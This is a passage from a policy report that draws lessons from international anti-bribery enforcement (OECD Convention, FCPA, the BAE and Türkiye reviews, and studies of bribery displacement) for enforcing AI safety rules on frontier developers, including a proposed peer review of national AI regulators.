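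Even a large fine is a limited deterrent against the gravest risks. If a model caused more damage than its developer could pay for, the company would go bankrupt and cover only part of the cost. A developer that knows this has less reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

### How long punishment takes

The OECD measured the time between the last criminal act and the punishment. For cases that ended in 2013, the average was 7.3 years, up from about two years in the earliest cases. Some of that rise was inevitable, because most parties had only recently made foreign bribery a crime when the Convention took effect. But nearly half of all the cases took between five and ten years, and the slowest took 15 years.

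Delay weakens deterrence even when punishment is certain. A company that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year treats a fine due in 7.3 years as if it were half the size. Its managers may also expect to have left by then.

Delay would do more damage in AI than in bribery, because once a model has been copied, regulators cannot get it back by fining the developer. Millicom first reported the Guatemalan payments in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and by the time the case ended, AI systems were already writing much of the industry's software. An AI prosecution that took as long would concern a model several generations out of date.

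### Remedies that act first

Under a licensing system, a developer must get permission before it trains a model or buys the chips. The authorities don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because training without permission is itself the offence. But careful developers must also wait while officials decide, and the officials need enough expertise to avoid approving everything. November's American rule on chip exports already requires permission in advance, though for reasons of national security.

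Inspections make violations more likely to be detected. An inspector with access to test results can spot a skipped evaluation before release, while the developer can still run it. But inspectors need the host government's consent, and a permissive state has little reason to give it. Norland's home country could instead ask chip suppliers to sell only to developers that accept inspections.

Courts can also issue injunctions. In the OECD's 427 cases, they ordered 67 defendants not to break bribery law again. An AI injunction would have to stop a particular training run or release, so the government would need evidence beforehand and a judge willing to act on a forecast. A judge in Norland's old home country would also have little power over a data centre abroad, unless the operator had assets or managers within the court's reach.

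Cutting off access is faster, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed, and a cloud company can suspend a customer just as quickly. But acting quickly makes mistakes more likely, so a good law would let officials cut off access first but require them to justify the decision to a court within days.

The threat of personal liability can influence executives before they act, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders the way a company can treat a fine as a business expense. In December 2025 a US judge sentenced Carl Zaglin, who had run a company selling tactical gear, to eight years over bribes in Honduras. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026) reports that new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year in 2022–2024. Because the American AI laws impose only civil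 penalties on developers, an executive who approves a false safety report faces little personal risk under them.

A licence for chips combined with the power to cut off cloud services looks strongest against Norland, because neither depends on the host government. Inspections and personal liability would be more effective against developers that stay at home.

### Protecting and paying informants

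An engineer who sees a laboratory skip a required test may be the only practical source of evidence. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who happens to discover a false report might have to rely on general employment law. New York's law has none of these protections.

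Protection from dismissal also does little for someone who expects the whole industry to shun them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, and FCPA cases can qualify. Rewards of this kind depend on large fines. Under the same formula, an AI whistleblower would receive nothing for a single first violation in New York, because the maximum fine is $1 million and sanctions must exceed that amount.

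Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* goes much further, proposing very large fines for prohibited AI development, payable to whoever reports it. Developers would carry insurance, and insurers would demand safe practices to limit their losses. If other countries refused to join, the United States could act alone and apply the rule to anyone operating within its borders or doing business with its citizens, wherever the violation took place. The proposal cites the FCPA as a precedent.

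Bounties could greatly raise the chance of detection. Suppose 50 people know about an illegal training run and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92 per cent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and a developer would restrict who knows what. Bribery schemes can also stay hidden when many people know of them, as TIGO's did, though a reward worth millions might have tempted one of the couriers to report it.

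The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) is a weaker precedent than the proposal suggests. As the Hoskins case showed, doing business with Americans is not enough to bring a foreigner under it. Congress would have to write a much broader law, and the United States would still have to collect the fine from a company with no assets there. Insurance would help only if Norland bought it, and a permissive state would not require that.

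Large rewards also attract false reports. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of winning a $10 million bounty on an invented claim would gain $100,000 on average. Rivals could file complaints to tie up a competitor, and an employee might let a small violation grow until the reward was worth claiming. Paying only after a court has confirmed the violation would remove most of the profit from inventing claims, and a penalty for knowingly false reports would remove more. But honest informants would then wait longer to be paid and worry more about getting something wrong.

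The host state could also prosecute an informant inside Norland for revealing trade secrets, so a visa might matter to them as much as the money.

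## Whether enforcement ended bribery or moved it

When a company stops paying bribes, the official still wants money, and a rival can still win the contract by paying. Enforcement can therefore stop every company it covers from bribing and still leave the total amount of bribery unchanged. Researchers have tried to measure how much bribery ended and how much moved, mostly by comparing companies from countries that joined the Convention with companies from other countries.

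### Counting bribes in Vietnam

Asking companies directly whether they pay bribes works badly, because stricter enforcement gives them more reason to lie. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) avoids this problem with a list experiment, using a yearly survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. Companies from Japan and South Korea, which belong to the Convention, invest there alongside companies from Taiwan and Singapore, which do not.

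Half the companies, chosen at random, saw a list of three harmless ways to speed up registering a business, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge. Each company reported how many of these things it had done, but not which ones, so none had to admit paying a bribe. The first group averaged 1.629 and the second 1.882. The difference of 0.253 means about 25 per cent of companies had paid a bribe.

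Jensen and Malesky then split the 5,689 companies that had entered Vietnam after 2005 into those that registered before and after 2010. That year, the OECD Working Group began a third round of reviews that looked at whether members actually punished foreign bribery.

| Share paying a bribe to register | Before 2010 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies from Convention countries | 30% | 22% |
| Companies from other countries | 21% | 27% |

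After adjustments for industry, company size and other differences, bribery rose by 14.4 percentage points among companies from countries outside the Convention and fell by about 5 points among companies from member countries. The fall came from companies whose home countries had investigated or punished at least one foreign bribe in the previous year, where bribery fell by about 8 points. Companies from members that did not enforce the Convention bribed about as often as before, which Jensen and Malesky count as a partial success because these companies' rivals were bribing more.

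It is unclear whether total bribery fell. Companies from Convention countries made up 59 per cent of foreign investors in Vietnam. If that share stayed constant, the proportion of all foreign companies paying bribes fell from about 26 to 24 per cent on the raw figures, but rose by about 3 percentage points on the adjusted figures.

The study covers one country and one kind of bribe. The survey also asked about kickbacks on government contracts, but only in the past year, so it could not compare them before and after 2010. It would also have missed a bribe paid through a law firm, because hiring a law firm was among the harmless items.

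The rise in bribery among outsiders may not be displacement either. Jensen and Malesky suggest that bribery may have been growing throughout Vietnam, which had recently joined the World Trade Organization. Officials may also have demanded more in bribes from outsiders to make up for lost income, or the Convention may have driven away investors and left some industries less competitive. The Convention would be responsible only under the last two explanations.

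### Rivals and middlemen

*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) formally models the idea about competition. In the model, a company can enter a market honestly or pay a bribe that guarantees entry, and each company earns less as more enter.

Suppose a market yields 12 in profit, shared equally, and a bribe costs 3. An outsider facing four rivals would earn 2.4, so the bribe isn't worth paying. If the Convention deters two of those rivals, the outsider would earn 4, which makes the bribe profitable.

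Some of the evidence from Vietnam fits the idea that enforcement moved bribery. After 2010, the share of new companies and capital coming from countries that enforced the Convention fell, while the share from non-members and weak enforcers rose. Companies from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. Vuong, Bach and Vu (2025) use the same survey for 2017 to 2020 and also describe foreign companies that transfer the risk of bribery to others.

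*Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, the Duke Center for International Development's summary of the 2021 study, states that bribery rose enough among non-members to offset the fall among members. The survey doesn't support so strong a claim, because the result depends heavily on the adjustments. Chapman and colleagues also did not directly measure competition between the two groups, and their data came only from Vietnam.

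Bribes paid through a subcontractor still violate the Convention, but they are harder to detect.

### A test across 195 countries

In *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (2026), Crippa, Malesky and Picci looked for the same pattern worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019, but used only the 658 that a country other than the company's own had pursued first. Counting every case would have made countries that prosecute their own companies look the most corrupt.

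Countries entered the third round of reviews at different times. Six years after a country entered, its companies' bribery cases had fallen by about one a year relative to those of countries outside the round. The average before entry was 0.74 a year. The fall can exceed 100 per cent because it is relative, so it also grows when companies from countries outside the round bribe more.

To separate compliance from displacement, Crippa and colleagues measured how strongly companies from each country competed with outsiders in each foreign market. They attributed the whole change to compliance where there was little competition, because outsiders had no openings to exploit there. They then assumed that compliance was the same everywhere and attributed the rest of the change in other markets to displacement.

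| Competition with outsiders | Change in the gap | Compliance | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.0007 | −0.0007 | 0 |
| Medium | −0.0010 | −0.0007 | +0.0003 |
| High | −0.0020 | −0.0007 | +0.0013 |

The figures are annual bribery cases for each pair of home and host countries. Where competition was strongest, outsiders added nearly two cases for every one that enforcement prevented.

This is the best evidence of displacement so far, but the last two columns depend on the assumption about compliance. If regulated companies pull back furthest from their most competitive markets, some of what looks like displacement is really compliance. Companies that learned to hide bribes better would also look as if they had stopped paying them. The averages can't be added up to a world total, because the groups contain different numbers of country pairs. The three studies are also not fully independent,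 since Malesky worked on all of them.

### Following the investment

The evidence on investment is more encouraging. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) reports that the United States won 53 FCPA cases between 1977 and 2004, almost none against foreign companies. It won more than 300 in the next 15 years, over a third of them against foreign companies. If the earlier enforcement had mainly shifted business to foreign rivals, enforcement that also reached those rivals should have shifted less.

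Christensen and colleagues compared investment before and after the mid-2000s. Investment from OECD countries in countries with a high risk of corruption fell by about 2.9 per cent, relative to the size of the investing economies. American investment fell no more than that of other OECD countries. Some non-OECD countries that already invested in these places invested more, but not enough to offset the fall.

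Many other things changed around 2005, including accounting rules, so the researchers also compared companies from the same countries. Foreign companies with a US listing or US operations cut capital spending in high-risk countries by about 16 per cent more than companies without those links. Companies subject to the FCPA spent about 43 more days examining potential acquisitions there, and companies already operating in such countries reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls.

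This evidence doesn't measure bribery. A company that abandons a factory in a corrupt country may have been planning to run it honestly, in which case the country loses the jobs without any reduction in bribes. The result is still compatible with bribery having moved to other companies, because one company outside the Convention that is willing to pay bribes could replace several honest investors. In a separate study of investment flows, Crippa found that the Convention changed international competition in ways that did not necessarily harm the companies it covered.

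### Did companies leave?

Displacement through rivals is different from relocation, in which the regulated company itself moves. A foreign company can loosen its ties to the FCPA most simply by giving up its American listing. In 2007 the SEC made this much easier, and a wave of foreign companies left. The economists Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz studied the departures and concluded in 2010 that these companies mostly no longer needed outside money to grow. Their study, however, tested the effect of post-Enron accounting rules, not bribery enforcement.

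Individual cases are hard to interpret. In May 2010, weeks after settling an American bribery case, Daimler announced that it would leave the New York exchange, but it blamed low trading volume there. Alstom, the French group that employed Hoskins, had left in 2004. Ten years later it pleaded guilty to accounting violations from its time as a listed company, and its American subsidiaries gave prosecutors further links to the United States. Delisting does not remove liability for past conduct, and a company with a large American business can still be prosecuted for later conduct.

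None of these studies tracks companies that moved their headquarters, so they can't show whether anti-bribery law drove any away. Moving would be an expensive way to keep bribing, since a local subcontractor can make the payment instead.

Companies in other industries do relocate in response to regulation. Crippa and colleagues cite research on carbon leakage, in which limits on greenhouse gases at home push emissions abroad, partly because companies move production and partly because they lose sales to foreign competitors. A factory owner who moves saves money on every tonne produced under laxer rules, and a frontier developer facing an outright ban would have an even stronger reason to move. The apparent lack of relocation in bribery is therefore weak reassurance for AI.

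### Alstom and the spread of enforcement

Enforcement displaces less bribery if other countries start enforcing too. American prosecutors may be able to prompt a country to start by punishing one of its companies, because its government then sees the fine go to the United States.

France is the usual example. By December 2014, when Alstom agreed to pay $772 million, then the largest criminal fine in an FCPA case, American authorities had collected large settlements over foreign bribery from Technip, Alcatel-Lucent and Total. French courts had punished hardly any companies for the same crime. General Electric bought most of Alstom's energy business the following year. Frederic Pierucci, the Alstom manager who had worked with Hoskins, later argued in a book that the prosecution had served to weaken Alstom for the sale. Prosecutors had arrested him a year before General Electric's bid became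 public, which makes it less likely that they built the case around the bid. The threat of a fine may still have made Alstom more willing to sell.

In December 2016 France passed a law known as Sapin II. It created an anti-corruption agency and required large companies to set up programmes to prevent bribery. It also let prosecutors settle with companies without a conviction, much as American prosecutors do. French prosecutors used the new procedure in a foreign bribery case in 2018.

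The sequence suggests that American pressure worked, but one country's history isn't enough to separate its effect from those of other possible causes. The OECD had also been criticising France for years, and a French budget minister had resigned in 2013 over a secret foreign bank account.

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested the idea on the Convention's original members, using data from 1998 to 2008. A country was about 20 times as likely to bring its first foreign bribery case after the United States had prosecuted one of that country's companies. Germany and Britain followed this pattern. Kaczmarek and Newman suggested that an American case alerts companies to the risk, brings local prosecutors more resources and embarrasses their government.

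Acorn and Allen (2021) found a much smaller effect in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, which extended the data to 2018 and used the OECD's own enforcement records for 29 countries. The same method now gave an increase of 4.5 times. When they also counted each country's later cases, the effect on the first case fell to 2.9 times, and they detected no effect on later cases. After they controlled for each country's exports to corrupt places, neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Germany and Britain export a lot to such places, which gives both American and local prosecutors more bribes to find.

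But failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none. In Acorn and Allen's model with exports included, the 95 per cent range for the effect on a country's first case runs from about half as likely to more than four times as likely. An American prosecution may still prompt a reluctant government to act once, but the evidence that it leads to lasting enforcement is poor.

### The arithmetic of displacement

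Suppose companies pay 100 bribes a year, and 80 of them come from companies that an anti-bribery treaty covers. If enforcement deters half of those, 40 bribes disappear. If a quarter of the 40 reappear elsewhere, the net reduction is 30. In general:

*net reduction = c × d × (1 − r)*

*c* is the share of conduct the law covers, *d* is the share of covered conduct it deters, and *r* is the share of deterred conduct that reappears. Even if the treaty deterred every bribe it covered, the net reduction would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. In every row of the table, *c* is 80 per cent and *d* is 50 per cent. Two of the rows use values of *r* from Crippa and colleagues' estimates as a rough illustration.

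| Share that reappears | Change in total bribes |
|---|---|
| 0% | −40 |
| 25% | −30 |
| 43% (medium competition) | −23 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 186% (high competition) | +34 |

Displacement makes the law less effective but still worth having if competitors the law doesn't cover pay less than one new bribe for each one it deters, on average. If they pay more than one, stricter enforcement increases bribery, and extending the law to them does more good than punishing the original companies harder.

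### Why a gap costs more in AI

If a bribe moves from one country to another, the first country at least benefits, but a dangerous AI model built abroad could still harm the country that banned it.

If ten developers each build a model with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If a treaty stops eight of them but two new ones start elsewhere, four remain. The number of projects has fallen by 60 per cent, as in the bribery example, but the chance of disaster has fallen by only about half, to 34 per cent. Partial coverage cuts the risk by a smaller proportion when each project is more dangerous. If each model had a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the same treaty would lower the total risk only from 99.9 to 94 per cent.

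The main reason for optimism is that a replacement developer, unlike a replacement briber, needs scarce chips, billions of dollars and experienced engineers. If the states that control the chip supply kept the two newcomers from starting, only two projects would remain and the chance of disaster would fall to 19 per cent.

A ban could also give the newcomers the resources they need. A company that gives up bribery leaves its rivals an opportunity, but a developer that stops training also frees chips, investors' money and staff, which can all go to a permissive state. The ban would therefore need controls on where the chips go next. It should also cover companies that pay a foreign contractor to do the forbidden training, since the Vietnamese evidence suggests that regulated companies turn to middlemen.

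Some displaced work would slow down. Developers that rely on distillation, for example, would have less to copy if the leading laboratories stopped releasing stronger models. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so the number of groups able to replace a banned developer will probably grow.

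## Getting other states to enforce: the OECD's peer review

American prosecutions of foreign companies seem to have done little to make other countries enforce their own bribery laws over the long term. The Convention's own method is peer review through the Working Group on Bribery, and every party has to take part.

### How a review works

According to the OECD (2024), a review begins with a questionnaire about the country's laws, institutions and cases. Two other countries serve as lead examiners. The country under review has a say in which two, but the examining countries choose their own experts.

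The examiners and OECD staff then visit for two to four days. They question the people who apply the law, such as prosecutors, judges and tax officials, and meet companies, academics and campaign groups. The government doesn't have to show them anything its own laws protect.

After the visit they draft a report with recommendations, and the country can comment on it. The full Working Group, which meets in Paris four times a year, debates the draft and adopts it by what the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* calls "consensus minus one". The reviewed country can have its objections printed in the report but can't block its adoption. The OECD publishes the report, and the country must report back in writing within two years, or sooner on urgent points. Slovakia, for example, has until June 2027 to report on seven high-priority recommendations and until June 2028 to report on all of them, according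 to the OECD's *The Slovak Republic needs to address serious deficiencies* (2026).

The questions have become harder with each round. Phase 1 compared the text of a country's law with the Convention, without visiting the country. In Phase 2, examiners looked at whether the country had the institutions to apply that law. In Phase 3, they checked whether the country had fixed the weaknesses found in Phase 2 and had brought any cases. Phase 4, which began in 2016, concentrates on enforcement and adapts the questions to each country. A country that does badly may have to repeat a phase.

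### From a letter to a public warning

The Working Group can't fine a country or restrict its trade. If a country keeps ignoring recommendations, the group can choose from a list of measures that are increasingly embarrassing for its government. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) shows the group using several of them at a single meeting in March 2025.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| More frequent progress reports | Britain, every quarter from 2008 |
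| Letter to a minister | Norway and Spain, 2025 |
| Invitation to the country's ambassador | Denmark, 2025, after late reports |
| Action plan, which the group can send back | Poland, 2025 |
| High-level mission to meet ministers | Peru, 2025 |
| Warning that the country's companies may need extra checks | Türkiye, 2026 |

The group can also publicly bar a country from moving on to the next phase.

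The warning about companies is the only measure here that could directly cost anyone money. If development banks responded by spending an extra month checking every bidder from the country, honest exporters would lose time and perhaps contracts, which would give them a reason to press their government for better enforcement. The country first receives the warning in private, so it can act before its exporters suffer.

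### Britain drops the BAE case

Britain ratified the Convention in 1998 without passing a new bribery law. It relied on a common-law offence and old statutes, the main ones dating from 1889 and 1906, which did not expressly mention foreign officials. The Working Group objected in 1999. The British government insisted that the old law already covered foreign bribery, but amended it in 2001 to make this explicit. The group still found the law too uncertain and asked for a new one in 2002 and again in 2005. A draft bill had meanwhile failed, partly because of disagreement over how to define bribery.

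On 14 December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery in Britain, dropped its investigation of the arms maker BAE Systems. The investigation concerned Al Yamamah, a huge contract to supply arms to Saudi Arabia. The government said that it had acted to protect national and international security. In a later court case, the government did not deny that Saudi officials had threatened to end cooperation against terrorism, and the judges worked on the basis that they had.

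Article 5 of the Convention forbids parties from letting national economic interest, or the effect on relations with another state, influence a bribery investigation. It doesn't mention national security, so Britain could do what a powerful customer wanted and still argue that it had kept to the treaty.

The Working Group was not persuaded, and in March 2007 the OECD (2007) announced an extra review of Britain, covering the BAE decision, the missing law and the lack of any foreign bribery prosecutions. Canada and France supplied the examiners, who sent 125 questions. The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008) criticises Britain for leaving many unanswered, including some about BAE. The British reply did not refer to the questions, so the examiners struggled to work out which ones it had skipped.

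They learned more from internal documents, which the government released because two campaign groups had challenged the SFO's decision in court. The High Court ruled the decision unlawful in April 2008, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned that ruling in July. CAAT, one of the two groups, recounts the case in *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008).

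The Working Group published its findings in October. It wanted a modern foreign bribery law, a workable way to hold companies liable, and an end to the Attorney General's power to instruct the SFO about individual cases. The OECD (2008) also warned that uncertainty about British law might lead banks and business partners to take extra care with British companies. By then Britain had 24 foreign bribery investigations open and had just won its first conviction, against the managing director of a security company who had paid £83,000 to two Ugandan officials. He received a suspended sentence.

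### Did the review cause the Bribery Act?

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it came into force in July 2011. The Act made bribing a foreign official a separate offence and also made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery. If anyone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010* (2018) explains that this offence covers foreign companies that do business in Britain, even if the bribe has no connection to the country.

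Pressure for a new law began long before the BAE affair. Bean and MacGuidwin (2013), in *Unscrewing the Inscrutable*, trace it to a royal commission that recommended consolidating the bribery statutes in 1976. A committee on standards in public life took up the idea in 1995, after scandals in Parliament, and the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews English law, published a draft bill in 1998. The warning about British companies also cannot explain the decision to try again, because the government had announced in May 2008, five months before the warning, that it would publish a draft bill in the next parliamentary session.

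But earlier reviews may well have influenced that decision. As late as March 2007 the government maintained that British law complied with the Convention, and it opposed a separate offence of foreign bribery. That month, shortly before it had to answer to the Working Group, it sent the subject back to the Law Commission, which later recommended the separate offence. Reform had been stuck for a decade, yet the new bill went from draft to law in just over a year. *The draft Bribery Bill* (Gay, 2009), a parliamentary briefing, mentions years of pressure, "not least from the OECD".

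The Working Group had also criticised the old rule on corporate liability, under which prosecutors had to prove wrongdoing by people at the top of the company. The failure-to-prevent offence removed that obstacle. The Ministry of Justice presents the OECD as one of several influences, but it may be understating the OECD's role, since few governments would admit to legislating under foreign pressure.

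Britain would probably have replaced its Victorian statutes eventually, but the review seems to have made this happen sooner and to have shaped the new law's provisions on foreign officials and companies. The scandal also helped by giving campaigners and journalists a reason to read the Working Group's criticisms. When the government postponed the Act's start in early 2011, the group's chair complained publicly. Rose (2012), in *The UK Bribery Act 2010 and Accompanying Guidance*, says the group's response grew more threatening over these years, but that it had no binding way to enforce its demands.

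The review didn't revive the Saudi investigation. The United States pursued BAE instead, and in March 2010 the company pleaded guilty there to a conspiracy that included false statements about its anti-bribery programme.

### Türkiye

The same methods have achieved much less in Türkiye. A review in October 2014 found serious gaps in its law, including weak corporate liability and no proper protection for whistleblowers. Türkiye submitted a follow-up report in 2017 and four more by October 2019. The Working Group sent a high-level mission in June 2021, but the OECD's *Türkiye should immediately address long-standing key recommendations to fight foreign bribery* (2022) still listed much the same gaps.

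Türkiye eventually raised the fines for companies and made state-owned enterprises liable. But according to the OECD's *Türkiye's foreign bribery enforcement remains poor and needs urgent overhaul* (2024), its authorities had still never held anyone liable for bribing a foreign official and had not investigated most of the allegations. The Middle East Forum, an advocacy group hostile to the Turkish government, reports in *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development Slams Turkey* that by 2026 Türkiye had fully carried out only 10 of the 71 recommendations from its latest review and had left 49 undone.

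On 9 July 2026 the Working Group warned that business partners and development banks might need to look more closely at Turkish companies. The OECD (2026) called the step exceptional. It followed almost two decades of criticism (Boguslawski, 2026, *Turkey gets rare OECD due-diligence warning over long-term anti-bribery failings*). Five months later, it is too early to judge the warning's effect.

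Britain received a similar threat and changed its law within two years. Its Law Commission was preparing a bill, campaigners could take the government to court, and newspapers followed the story. In Türkiye, the examiners found that judges and prosecutors had become less independent. Outside criticism seems to work only when people inside the country can safely use it.

### What the participants think

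In 2015 a political scientist surveyed the state delegates and OECD staff involved in the Working Group. She invited 192 people and 74 replied, nearly all of them delegates. She also held 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020.

About 76 per cent of respondents thought the group put strong peer pressure on states, but only 51 per cent thought it created strong public pressure. Just under 70 per cent rated it highly for helping countries learn from one another. About 84 per cent agreed that without the group they would find it hard to know what other countries were doing about bribery.

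Nine in ten delegates said they personally felt the pressure, and some described tense meetings and nerves before their own country's turn. Delegates particularly dreaded having to repeat a review, which takes up officials' time across several ministries. One delegate said they sometimes spent longer negotiating the press release than the report.

Much of this pressure, however, reaches only the delegates at the meetings. A delegate from the justice ministry may go home determined to act and find that the finance ministry has barely heard of the Working Group. The interviews suggest that public pressure has more potential, since it falls on the whole government, but the public seldom cares about bribes paid abroad. When one delegate's government received a bad report, hardly anyone noticed. Several delegates said that a big scandal did more than any review, and that the review then became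 useful because it already listed reforms to make. Britain after the BAE scandal and Germany after the Siemens scandal both fit this pattern.

Learning was limited in a similar way, because delegates who picked up investigative methods and made contacts abroad could not use them without staff and money. Most interviewees thought political will mattered more than any of these mechanisms.

The survey's respondents take part in the reviews and may overrate them, so their doubts are more convincing than their praise. Fewer than four in ten of those asked responded, and the survey left out the politicians whose will is in question.

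### Counting the cases

By the end of 2024, a quarter of a century after the Convention came into force, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative proceedings. But 16 of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind, according to the OECD.

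Governments supply these figures themselves. A government that wants to look active can report its cases promptly, while one that ignores allegations has no cases to report, so its figures look the same as those of a country whose companies pay no bribes. Zero cases may mean that companies aren't bribing if the country is small and has few exporters, but probably not if it is a large exporter of arms or construction services.

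A useful check would compare a country's own cases with those that foreign authorities have brought against its companies. If other countries have punished ten of its companies and it has punished none, its own police have probably missed something. Crippa and colleagues used foreign-initiated cases in their study of displacement for a similar reason. The comparison would still leave out bribes that nobody has found.

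### What should Phase 5 look like?

Phase 4 is due to end in 2026, and the Working Group is now designing Phase 5. The group collected written comments in April and May and met companies, lawyers, academics and campaigners in Paris in June. *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Daniel, 2026) describes the debate. Bonucci is a former OECD director for legal affairs and was on the team that examined Britain in 2008.

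They want the intensity of a review to depend on what a country is doing now, not on its reputation. The United States has long been the most active enforcer, but it has recently brought fewer cases and taken less part in the group. A lighter review based on its past record would miss this.

They also want more evidence from sources outside government. Bodies such as Transparency International and the International Bar Association would collect reports from their members and pass them to the Working Group before each meeting. A lawyer who knows of a suppressed case could then report it without approaching the authorities who suppressed it, which matters in countries where informants risk retaliation. The Working Group would still make its own assessment.

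Most parties now have adequate statutes, so Bonucci and Daniel would have reviewers spend less time on legal texts and more on how long investigations take and how they end. Each country would also set goals for the next round. Bonucci and Daniel concede that promises are easy to make and hard to test, so the goals should supplement an examination of past conduct.

Other participants asked for enforcement figures broken down by year. Participants were less enthusiastic about comparing countries side by side, since governments dislike league tables and can manipulate them. Money is short, and several governments are tired of answering similar questions from different international bodies. The proposal for outside reports is probably the most valuable, because it addresses the main weakness of the statistics at little cost.

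### A peer review for AI rules

Peer review for AI would need rules that the participating states had agreed on. Suppose a group of states had adopted the package of rules that looked most workable across borders, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and tell the truth about safety. Each state would enforce these rules against its own developers, and the others would check that it did.

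The examiners would review the government, not the models. They would first ask, much as in Phases 1 and 2, whether the law covers a company that trains its model in a foreign data centre, whether the regulator has staff who can understand a safety test, and whether it can demand documents. In later reviews, they would examine the regulator's case files.

| What examiners would inspect | Warning sign |
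|---|---|
| Incident reports | The regulator files them without asking the developer any questions |
| Investigations, including those it declined to open or closed early | No written reasons, or a minister intervened |
| Independent audits | Auditors find failures and nothing follows |
| Complaints from employees | The regulator passes an informant's name to the employer |

Suppose a regulator received 40 incident reports in a year and mishandled eight of them. Examiners who picked ten reports at random and followed each from arrival to decision would have a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one mishandled report. The examiners have to choose the sample themselves, because a regulator would naturally choose good examples.

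The panel should include one state with a capable AI testing institute and another with experience prosecuting companies, since few officials know both subjects. The reviewed state could object to an expert who had recently worked for a competitor of its developers. As in the Working Group, it should not be able to veto the report. Employees and outside researchers should be able to send evidence through an intermediary, for the reason Bonucci and Daniel give.

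Confidentiality would be a bigger problem than it is in bribery cases, because a foreign examiner might want to see a rival's training methods. Most of the review wouldn't require access to them. To judge whether a regulator followed up an incident, an examiner needs the dates, the correspondence and the reasons for the decision, but not the model's files or code. Where technical details did matter, examiners could read them in a secure room and leave without copies.

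The Working Group lets a country withhold whatever its own law protects. If a peer review for AI had the same exception, a government could withhold any embarrassing file by classifying it. A better rule would require the government to list each file it withheld and have an independent official, such as a judge with security clearance, confirm the reason. The published report would give the number of files withheld.

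The BAE case also suggests a clause on national security. A government will be tempted to spare a developer that supplies its army or leads a race with a rival power, and it may be right that a prosecution would expose secrets. The treaty could let governments decline to prosecute on national security grounds but require them to give written reasons and show that they had considered alternatives, such as a closed hearing. The examiners who reviewed the BAE decision asked whether Britain had looked for alternatives to ending the investigation.

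The OECD's timetable would be much too slow for AI. Phase 4 has taken ten years to cover all the members, and several generations of models could be released during the two-year wait for a follow-up report. Yearly reviews would be affordable if they concentrated on the few countries with frontier developers, with quarterly reports from any that fell behind, as Britain had to provide in 2008. Countries that only host data centres would need a shorter review, in which examiners would ask whether the authorities could even detect a very large training run.

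### Who would run it?

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of them. Its members have the technical knowledge that a justice ministry lacks, but most don't enforce laws. They also depend on developers for access, often under voluntary agreements, which gives them a reason to avoid offending those developers. An institute that took part in its own government's decisions would also be reviewing its own work.

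The OECD has the opposite strengths. Its staff know how to run a review and publish an unwelcome report, but they would need new funding and expertise. The best arrangement seems to be a small, separate secretariat at the OECD that borrows technical experts from the institutes. China is not an OECD member and was not among the network's founders. It could still be allowed to join, since Brazil, Russia and South Africa belong to the Working Group without belonging to the OECD, but it might well refuse to submit to a body it had no part in designing.

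### States that refuse the rule

Peer review can't do much about a state that has never accepted the rule. Norland's new host would be no more willing to admit foreign examiners than inspectors, and a critical report might even attract developers who want to avoid the rule. Türkiye's record is in a way more discouraging, because Türkiye did accept the rule and still went more than 20 years without punishing anyone.

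Outsiders do sometimes ask to join. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally applied to join the Convention in 2025, and Ukraine joined the Working Group that December. Saudi Arabia, whose officials featured in the BAE affair, now attends as a participant, and the group's chair expects it to apply by the end of 2026. Such countries want the respectability that membership brings, and in some cases they also want to join the OECD. An AI agreement would need to offer something comparable, and access to chips is the obvious candidate.

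If the states that control the chip supply gave quicker licences to countries with good reviews, a host that valued its data centres would have a reason to join and then to enforce. A warning like the one to Türkiye would also have a definite consequence, because suppliers would start checking every large order from the country warned. Licensing decisions would have to depend on published findings, or governments would suspect the United States of using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. Faster licences would also give no leverage over a country with enough chips of its own.

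Peer review is therefore best suited to countries that have passed the law but neglect to enforce it, whether because they lack staff or because they don't want to upset a national champion. Those countries could matter a good deal, since a developer looking to relocate may prefer a respectable country with lax enforcement to one that openly rejects the rules.

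## Coordinating investigations and settlements across countries

Peer review pushes each country to punish its own companies. But a large bribery scheme usually breaks the law in several countries, and prosecutors in each may want the same documents, witnesses and money. If they don't coordinate, a company may pay several times for one bribe, or the first country to settle may take most of what the company can afford.

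### Siemens, Munich and Washington

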